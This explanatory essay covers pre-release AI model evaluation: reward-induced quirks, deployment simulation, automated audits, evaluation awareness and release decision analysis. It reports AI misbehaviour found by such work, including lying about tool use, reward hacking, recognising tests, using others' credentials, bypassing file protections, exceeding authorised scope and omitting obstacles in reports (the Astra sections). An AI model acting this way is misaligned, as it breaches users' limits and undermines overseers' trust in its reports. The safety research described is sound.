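With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. If the model had merely picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

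The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern but not why mentions of goblins became more common from one release to the next. OpenAI then examined the training process, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

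OpenAI applied that reward only in the Nerdy condition, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, some of the model's outputs containing the tic were later used for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model learned it as part of its normal style. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other words that were part of the tic. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which a simple word count would not have shown.

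OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed goblins in its responses as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

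The evidence that the Nerdy reward was the cause is good but incomplete. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it used or how large the scoring difference was, and it doesn't report retraining a model without that reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. But its comparison is easy to reuse. A team can take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one sycophantic and one not, and check which reward signals score the sycophantic one higher. OpenAI could have run this check on its thumbs-vote signal in April 2025.

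The investigation also suggests two improvements. The first is to break down the count by personality, which in November might have exposed the source about four months earlier, before GPT-5.5 inherited the habit. The second is to measure overfamiliarity directly, since users had complained about that and a count of goblins doesn't measure it. OpenAI explained the goblins, but its account doesn't establish whether the model had become less overfamiliar.

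### Replaying real conversations with a candidate

OpenAI counted goblins in conversations that users had already had. To measure a candidate before release, a team needs realistic conversations with a model that the public hasn't used yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI gets them. The method has five steps:

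1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, after removing identifying details. Cut each one just after a user's message. The part before the cut is the prefix.
2. Have the candidate write the next response to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Settle on a grader for each known or newly found fault, freeze it, and count how often the fault appears. That rate is the forecast.
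5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If the graders are frozen, any difference between forecast and outcome comes from the model or the simulation, not from a change in what counts as a fault.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and tested the method retrospectively on earlier GPT-5 models. They report that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. They mainly compared the method with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave and that OpenAI uses in launch decisions.

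When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, such as hate speech and sexual material, because Challenging Prompts doesn't cover the other behaviours. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts. The scores were therefore tied, and the researchers counted ties as wrong predictions.

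A reviewer can't know before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation's lead was much smaller. It got the direction right 20 times, and Challenging Prompts did so 16 times.

The researchers also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better overall, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a few large errors outweighed the gains, as these selected rates per 100,000 responses show.

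| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly anticipated a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say their audit would have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, so the method was better at finding the fault than at predicting its frequency.

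General sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours. The closest are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, and the simulation underestimated both. It forecast that the rate of encouraging emotional reliance would fall slightly, but it rose to about two and a half times the old rate. The forecast would have falsely reassured a reviewer trying to avoid a repeat of April 2025.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to prefixes from its own live conversations. Any gap between the simulated and live rates had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, and these differences accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation used a different system from the product to generate responses, which they say they have since fixed. They also improved the simulation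 after GPT-5.4's release, so they made the final forecasts after the launch but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method, and published the history of these changes.

This method can miss faults that develop gradually, because the candidate writes only one response per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in the prefix, so the method doesn't test how the candidate behaves after ten turns of its own flattery. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated more turns, but those experiments were preliminary, so testers still need to hold long conversations with the candidate.

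The method can also miss rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure any that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

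### Whether the model recognises the test

A candidate model may behave well in an evaluation because of evaluation awareness, meaning it has worked out that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations.

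They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test for behaviour such as deception. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment evaluations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model, but weaker evidence about how much the conventional evaluations distort behaviour. The detector often relied on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py, and a model can recognise a coding exam without changing how it writes code. The results could also understate the distortion, because a model may recognise a test and never mention it in its reasoning.

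### Automated auditors

Deployment simulation shows how a candidate responds to what users have recently asked. To test the candidate in situations that are rare or haven't happened yet, a team can have another model create them, using a tool such as Petri, which Anthropic released for free in October 2025. In Petri, an auditor model gets a short description of a scenario, plays the user, and makes up any files or tool results needed. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral.

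An audit can run for many turns, so it can find faults that a single response would not reveal. But its scores don't predict what users will encounter. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 scenarios and explains that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the number of scenarios that could provoke a given behaviour is largely arbitrary.

Even comparisons can mislead if the set-up changes. Slater and colleagues ran Petri on coding agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. When they gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, the average score for one pair of models fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. When they gave it transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related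 benchmark, another pair's average rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark had most of the same effect.

Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy, defined as supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. The three judge models agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 depending on the behaviour. Each condition had only about 20 audits, so the exact scores are uncertain. Even so, a team that updates its auditor between releases can't compare a new score with an archived one. It has to audit the old model again with the same auditor, instructions, materials and judges.

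Much recent work tries to make audits more realistic. *Petri 2.0* introduced a filter for implausible auditor behaviour and rewrote many scenarios, which together cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions afterwards. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the temptation to misbehave was now so well hidden among ordinary details that some models missed it. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves better.

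Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge mistook the audit for the real conversation in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, but Slater and colleagues found less reward hacking with a codebase, so it is unclear how realism affects the behaviour an audit measures. Better prompts alone may not be enough to make sycophancy audits realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual prompts were hard to distinguish from real ones, but which failed to make long sycophancy audits more realistic.

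In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a public coding session partway through and let an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. A judge then compared transcripts with other real sessions. It picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the real sessions they came from and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. This comparison used only ten source sessions, but the approach is promising for a release team because it starts from real use and still gives the candidate several turns.

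Lim and Neo used it to measure overeagerness, or doing more than the user authorised, in three current models. Each model was worst in a different scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed file protections, and Kimi K3 most often went beyond answering when the user had only asked questions. If the evaluation had used only one of these scenarios, the choice of scenario would have determined which model ranked worst. A measure of sycophancy should also cover several situations, such as a false claim, a bad business plan and a quarrel with a friend.

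### What to keep out of training

Once a team has a good measure of a fault, it will want to use that measure to fix the model, and Goodhart's law then applies to the new measure too. OpenAI's treatment of the goblins is a small example. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words, which dealt with the likely cause. It also filtered those words out of the training data and told the model not to use them, which lowers the count whether or not the cause is gone. The model could still be overfamiliar in other words.

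The team should therefore divide its prompts and graders before it starts the repair. It can use one set of prompts and one grader to guide the work. For the release review, it should hold back a second set of prompts, a set of hand-labelled replies, and a grader that different people wrote from the same definition of the fault. If the prompts leak into training data, a tool such as Bloom can generate new scenarios with little effort. New scenarios offer less protection if the team trained the model on scores from the same grader that scores them, since the model may have learned what that grader overlooks.

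Deployment simulation needs an extra precaution. OpenAI takes its prefixes from users who let it use their conversations to improve its models, so those conversations could also end up in training. The team can exclude the sampled conversations from training or use ones that took place after it finished collecting training data. If a candidate fails the review and the team tries several more versions against the same prompts, the next review needs new prompts.

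Expert testers should try the repaired model as well, without being told what the team changed. If the measured rate has fallen to almost zero but the testers still find the model too eager, the team should go back to the testers' examples and look for an explanation it missed.

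## Deciding when scores and testers still disagree

A team may run out of time before it can measure what worries its testers, or the measurement may be inconclusive. Someone then has to choose between releasing the candidate, delaying it, running another test, and releasing it to a small group of users. In decision analysis, the study of choices under uncertainty, the company estimates how likely a fault is, given the evidence, and then how good or bad the outcome of each option would be with and without the fault.

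### When a good score counts against a fault

A good score is evidence against a fault only if the fault would have lowered the score. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2004) calls a test severe if it would very probably have detected an error that was present. Passing a severe test is therefore a good indication that the error is absent. By this standard, OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 was a poor test for sycophancy, and OpenAI acknowledged that the test lacked the right signals.

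The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a piece of evidence if the fault exists by its probability if the fault doesn't. A ratio above 1 supports the fault, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 provides almost no evidence either way.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the ratio for a model that gives no harmful answers on a 520-prompt safety benchmark. If the company hopes it has halved the model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, so the clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same result barely changes the odds.

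### The chance of a fault after both signals

The numbers in this example are invented. A company finds that 5% of its candidate models have a serious fault. Its testers object to 60% of faulty candidates and 15% of sound ones. Its A/B tests are positive for 80% of faulty candidates and 85% of sound ones. The testers have objected to the latest candidate, but its A/B test is positive.

The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4 for the objection and 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 for the A/B result. If the two signals are independent once we know whether the candidate is faulty, the company can multiply them by the original odds:

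odds of a fault = (5/95) × 4 × 0.94 = 0.198

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.198/1.198, or about 16.5%. Counting candidates gives the same answer. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. Both signals appear for 24 of the faulty candidates and about 121 of the sound ones, so about 24 out of 145 candidates with both signals, or about 16.5%, are faulty.

The A/B test may have involved thousands of users and the expert test only a handful of people, but the A/B result alone lowers the chance of a fault only from 5% to 4.7%. A large sample measures users' preferences precisely, but the result is still weak evidence about faults because users like faulty candidates almost as often as sound ones. If the company has also trained on users' votes, so that 90% of faulty candidates win their A/B tests, the ratio becomes 1.06 and a win slightly raises the chance of a fault.

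The candidate still has about a five in six chance of being sound, so the testers are probably wrong about it. Whether the company should act on their objection depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsound model than to hold back a sound one.

### Release, delay or test

If releasing a faulty model causes a loss of 10, a 16.5% chance of a fault gives release an expected loss of 0.165 × 10, or 1.65. A delay long enough to find and fix the fault causes a loss of 1 whether or not the fault exists, so delay is better. The two options have the same expected loss when the chance of a fault is 10%.

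The company could also build a targeted test for the behaviour the testers described. The test costs 0.15 and is right 90% of the time, whether the candidate is faulty or sound. The company would delay the release if the test found the fault and go ahead if it didn't.

| Source of cost | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the test | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The test finds a fault, rightly or wrongly, and the company delays | 23.2% | 1 | 0.23 |
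| The test misses a real fault and the company releases | 1.65% | 10 | 0.17 |
| Total | | | 0.55 |

Testing costs about half as much as delaying and a third as much as releasing. The test is worth paying for because the company's decision depends on the result. A positive result raises the chance of a fault to 64%, and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. If the company would delay whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing. If the test cost more than 0.60, delaying immediately would be the better choice.

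In April 2025, OpenAI could also have run a quick test for sycophancy before deciding. With numbers like these, that would have been better than either launching the update or withholding it, the two options OpenAI describes.

A limited release is another way to get information. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the loss from launching and catches 80% of faults. A caught fault causes a loss of 0.5 from harm to the first users plus 1 from the delay, and a missed fault causes the full loss of 10. The expected loss is 0.63, slightly worse than with the targeted test, and some users encounter a fault that the company already suspected. A limited release works better after a clean test, when its expected loss is 0.17, compared with 0.22 for an immediate full release.

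If testers object to sound models as often as to faulty ones, their objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence of a fault. The chance of a fault is then 4.7%, and the company should release because the expected loss is 0.47 from release and still 1 from delay. The targeted test would reduce the expected loss to 0.34, but only if the company had another way of knowing what to look for. If good testers try the candidate and don't object, the chance of a fault falls to 2.3%. The expected loss is then 0.23 from release and 0.29 from testing first, so the test is no longer worth running.

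### How much the answer depends on the numbers

No company knows these rates precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. If p is the chance of a fault, the expected loss is 0.25 + 1.8p from testing first, 10p from releasing and 1 from delaying. Testing first therefore has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 3% and 42%.

A log of testers' past flags is usually short. If it records objections to 6 of 10 faulty candidates and 3 of 20 sound ones, the best estimate of the testers' likelihood ratio is 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 13. The chance of a fault could therefore be from 6% to 39%. Testing first is the best choice throughout that range, so the company can act without a better estimate.

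A company with no log can use structured expert elicitation. Each expert privately gives an estimate and a range, sees the others' anonymous estimates and reasons, and then revises their own estimate. The experts don't have to agree on a number. If one expert says 8% and another says 30%, both estimates support testing first.

The accuracy of the targeted test matters more. If it catches only 60% of faults, the expected loss from testing first rises to 0.99, and testing first has little or no advantage over delaying. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the procedure on a model known to have the problem and recording how often the procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this detection rate. Laboratories also need to know how often the procedure reports a fault in an acceptable model. One clean run of a procedure that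 flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones is stronger evidence of safety than five clean runs of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones.

The decision can depend on whether the testers' objections are independent. If a second tester with the same record objects independently, the chance of a fault rises to 44%, and the company should delay without paying for a test. If the second tester objected only after talking to the first, the chance is still 16.5%, and the company should test. Kaur similarly warns that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer, has run one trial rather than 100.

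A company that asks an AI model whether more testing is worthwhile should check the answer. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gave models deployment decisions in which they could pay for evidence first. The models paid for evidence much more often when the possible harm was severe and less often when the evidence was expensive. But raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they paid by at most 21 percentage points, even though they frequently cited probability as a reason.

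### Who bears the cost, and what can't be undone

The loss of 10 assigned to a faulty release should include harm to users. A company that counts only its own losses, such as a rollback and bad press, might set it at 2. Its expected loss from releasing is then 0.33, against 0.42 for testing first, so it releases. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the release. Before the results arrive, the company should write down how large a loss it thinks a fault would cause and who would bear it.

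Some of these people may never have chosen to use the product. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

Delay also has a downside for users, who keep using an older model that may have worse faults. And a delay might not fix anything, so an objection is a poor reason to postpone a launch if nobody investigates it. If nobody can work out what bothered the testers, and the delay removes the fault only half the time, the expected loss from delaying is 1.83, which is more than the loss from releasing.

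Irreversible harms need a stricter standard. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, but no company can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that define it. Sam Altman gave this reason in July 2025 for postponing OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely to run more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*.

If releasing a fault causes a loss of 100 instead of 10, testing first has an expected loss of 2.04, while delay still has a loss of 1, because the test misses too many faults. Requiring clean results from two independent tests of the same quality would reduce the expected loss to 0.79. The second test needs to be different enough to catch faults the first misses, so new prompts with the same grader may not be enough.

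### Comparing decision rules

Companies usually set a rule for combining signals before they see any candidate. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the example, averaged over all candidates, including those on which testers and users agree.

| Rule | Faulty candidates released | Sound candidates delayed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
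| Follow the A/B test | 80% | 15% | 0.55 |
| Delay if either signal is bad | 32% | 28% | 0.46 |
| Delay if testers object | 40% | 15% | 0.37 |
| If testers object, run the targeted test | 46% | 1.5% | 0.30 |
| Run the targeted test on every candidate | 10% | 10% | 0.34 |

In the table, following the A/B test does worse than releasing everything because the table counts only the harm from faults and delays. The A/B test also shows whether users like the product better, which is a good reason to run it, but it is nearly useless for detecting this fault.

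A weighted score adds the signals together, which can work well when they are independent, because adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios. In the example, the testers' objection should get a weight of 1.39 towards a fault, about 23 times the weight of 0.06 that the positive A/B result should get against it. The score fails if the company gives the A/B test more weight because more people took part. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) adds that a good combined score usually takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that experimenters can find its results hard to understand.

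Spotify gives its metrics separate roles, and a single bad result can stop a launch. It recommends shipping a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric is shown to be within its permitted loss, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment passes its quality checks.

The any-signal veto protects users best when each signal rarely raises a false alarm, but it fails as the company adds signals. If ten testers each object to 15% of sound candidates, independently of one another, together they will block 80% of sound candidates. Guardrail metrics have the same problem. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if a change does no harm and each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of confirming this, all ten will confirm it less than 11% of the time. They recommend designing each test for higher power. To keep an 80% chance of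 shipping a good change, each guardrail and the success metric would need about 98% power, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users.

Whether a second signal should have a veto depends on what the company should do when the two signals disagree. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that organisations accept more bad projects when any one reviewer can approve them, and reject more good ones when all reviewers must approve. It also shows that requiring a second approval is worthwhile only if a project should be rejected when the reviewers disagree. In the example, when the testers are content but the A/B result is negative, the chance of a fault is only 3.2%. That is too low to justify delaying the release, so the A/B test shouldn't have a veto over this fault.

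False alarms are common even with good testers. In the example, testers object to about 17% of all candidates, and five out of six of those objections are wrong because sound candidates greatly outnumber faulty ones. A manager who looked only at that record might conclude the testers were unreliable and start overruling them. The testers might also start keeping their doubts to themselves to avoid blame for another delay. If each objection leads to a delay, a false alarm causes a loss of 1. If it leads to the targeted test, the average loss is 0.25, including losses from the occasional wrong test result. A company that loses little by checking objections can encourage testers to report weaker suspicions.

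That is the main argument for a veto with a deadline for evidence. An objection stops the release for a fixed period, perhaps five working days, while the team looks for the fault. This rule had the lowest average cost in the example, but it misses any fault that testers don't notice, so it still releases 46% of faulty candidates. It also gives the launch team a reason to work slowly if the model is released automatically when the deadline passes. An untested candidate with a 16.5% chance of a fault is still worth delaying, so the team should have to make a decision at the deadline, and serious concerns should delay the release by default.

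### The burden of proof

When evidence stays inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the Department of Defense to take images of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers required the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. The engineers needed this proof to get the images, but only the images could provide it. Managers did not pursue the request. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

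The engineers had a model of debris damage, but they were applying it to a piece about 400 times larger than the standard one in its database. It predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, but they discounted this because they believed the model overestimated damage. Managers then heard that there was no danger to the flight, with little discussion of the uncertainty. A tile expert had also told one engineer that nothing could be done about severe damage. If that had been true, the images would have been of little use to the crew, but managers had not looked into ways to reduce the danger.

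OpenAI similarly put the burden on its testers in April 2025, when it had no sycophancy evaluation that could have supported them. The company has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B test results look good.

Several policy proposals would put the burden of proof on the developer for every high-risk release. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by regulators. They could do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. The best reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the model, the logs and the staff to test it, and they gain from the launch while users bear much of the harm.

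The main objection is that developers can't prove the absence of rare faults. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. To rule out a harm rate of 1% in favour of half that rate, a developer would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer, and for a rate of 0.01% about 92,000. A strict rule could therefore stop every release, even one that would replace a worse model, while a lax rule could produce long documents that reassure people without good reason. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges this last criticism of safety cases. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) supports strict safety cases but accepts that it may be impossible to produce watertight ones for very advanced models before training. It also suggests setting thresholds by type of risk, with less tolerance for an irreversible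 loss of control.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as enough evidence. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes claims that are highly probable from claims that have survived a test likely to refute them if they were false. If only 5% of a company's candidates are faulty, an untested one is 95% likely to be sound, but no one has checked whether it is. Those odds can justify releasing it when a fault would be easy to reverse. When a fault would be serious, the developer should have to show that it ran a test capable of finding it.

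It is reasonable to demand that a company check every candidate model for faults that people can already describe and test for, but not for every fault someone might imagine. In the example, testing every candidate is better than waiting for an objection if releasing a fault is more than about 12 times as bad as a delay. A company that considers reinforcing users' delusions worse than that should test every candidate for it, even if no tester has objected.

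## Who can stop a release, and on what evidence

A rule for combining evidence has no effect unless someone has the authority to apply it. OpenAI overruled its testers' objections when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and a week later it promised to give such objections formal weight.

### What OpenAI promised

In its post-mortem, OpenAI said it would require explicit approval of a model's behaviour for every launch, based on quantitative and qualitative evidence. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, like failures on its safety evaluations. It committed to blocking launches because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

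The company did not say who gives this approval, how serious an objection has to be, or whether testers can stop a launch themselves. If testers can only advise the person who decides, their position has changed little since April 2025, except that someone now has to formally consider their advice.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's main conclusion from the episode was more limited, namely that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy and should speed up its work on them. Such tests would catch another sycophantic model, but the promise to act on qualitative signals matters more for faults that nobody has a test for.

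OpenAI has published evidence that it kept its promise to measure sycophancy. In August 2025, it included a sycophancy test in GPT-5's system card, the safety document published with the model. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. That October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The chapters on model safety, health, hallucination and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no heading for sycophancy, although the tests with simulated users in mental health conversations may cover part of it.

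There is no public evidence that OpenAI has ever stopped a launch because its testers objected while the A/B results looked good. This is only weak evidence that it broke its promise to do so, because companies rarely announce the candidates they reject. Outsiders could learn more from the behaviour approvals that OpenAI promised for each launch, but no public record of these exists either.

### What is known about GPT-6.1 Astra

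OpenAI has publicly stopped at least one release because of a model's behaviour. On 28 September 2026, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users.

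Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. But it did better than earlier models on what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping short when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

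An invented example shows why reviewers need to examine this trade-off closely. Suppose a model meets an obstacle in 1,000 tasks. The old version gives up on 400 and tries workarounds on the other 600. If 5% of its workarounds are unauthorised, it takes 30 unauthorised actions. The new version gives up on 100 tasks and tries workarounds on 900. If 5% are unauthorised, the total rises to 45, although the new version is no more likely to break a rule on any one attempt. If the total rises to 90 instead, the rate has doubled to 10%, so the model has also become less careful about limits. Users are worse protected in both cases, but the causes call for different repairs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

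OpenAI probably based this decision at least partly on measurements, and not only on its testers' unease. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that internal tests found higher levels of deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, which suggests that OpenAI had counted instances of it. OpenAI also had suitable tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published 25 days earlier, has sections on obeying restrictions, on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and on forecasts of misbehaviour that OpenAI made by simulating its staff's use of Codex.

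The press accounts give no scores or threshold and do not identify who made the decision. It is also unclear from them whether expert testers noticed the faults before the tests revealed them. They mention no A/B test, so it is unclear whether there were good user results to overrule. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

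The case shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch over a behavioural fault, even in a model that has improved in other ways, but it leaves open what the company would do if its only evidence were that experienced testers disliked the model.

OpenAI has also released models with known regressions of a similar kind. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. On 17 November 2026, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of its safety results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were "more likely to omit known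 obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it acknowledged had become worse at reporting obstacles. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Astra met the same standard or OpenAI relaxed it. The decisions could be consistent, since the regression in GPT-6.1 may have been larger and that model also had a problem with scope. thezvi also doubts that similar scores mean similar behaviour, because Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

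Some testers' public reactions to the release also conflicted with the model's scores. According to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined benchmark score, with 62 points to the leader's 65. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and strange. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it practically unusable eight minutes after the launch, which is weak evidence unless he had tried it beforehand. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's own testers had similar reactions or whether anyone responded to them.

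### Staff surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic has given expert judgement formal weight for a different reason. It asked its staff a question that it could no longer answer with its tests.

Until February 2026, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, required stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests could rule this out as long as models failed them. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month the policy was rewritten, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of these tests and that its conclusion about the threshold rested primarily on an internal survey. Anthropic also surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

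| Model | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None thought it could fully automate the job |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools around it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on those tools |

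These samples are small. If 17% of a large workforce believed a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would contain no one with that view about 5% of the time. The samples weren't random either. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose some of its heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool. They know the model well, but they may be unusually skilled at using it or enthusiastic about it.

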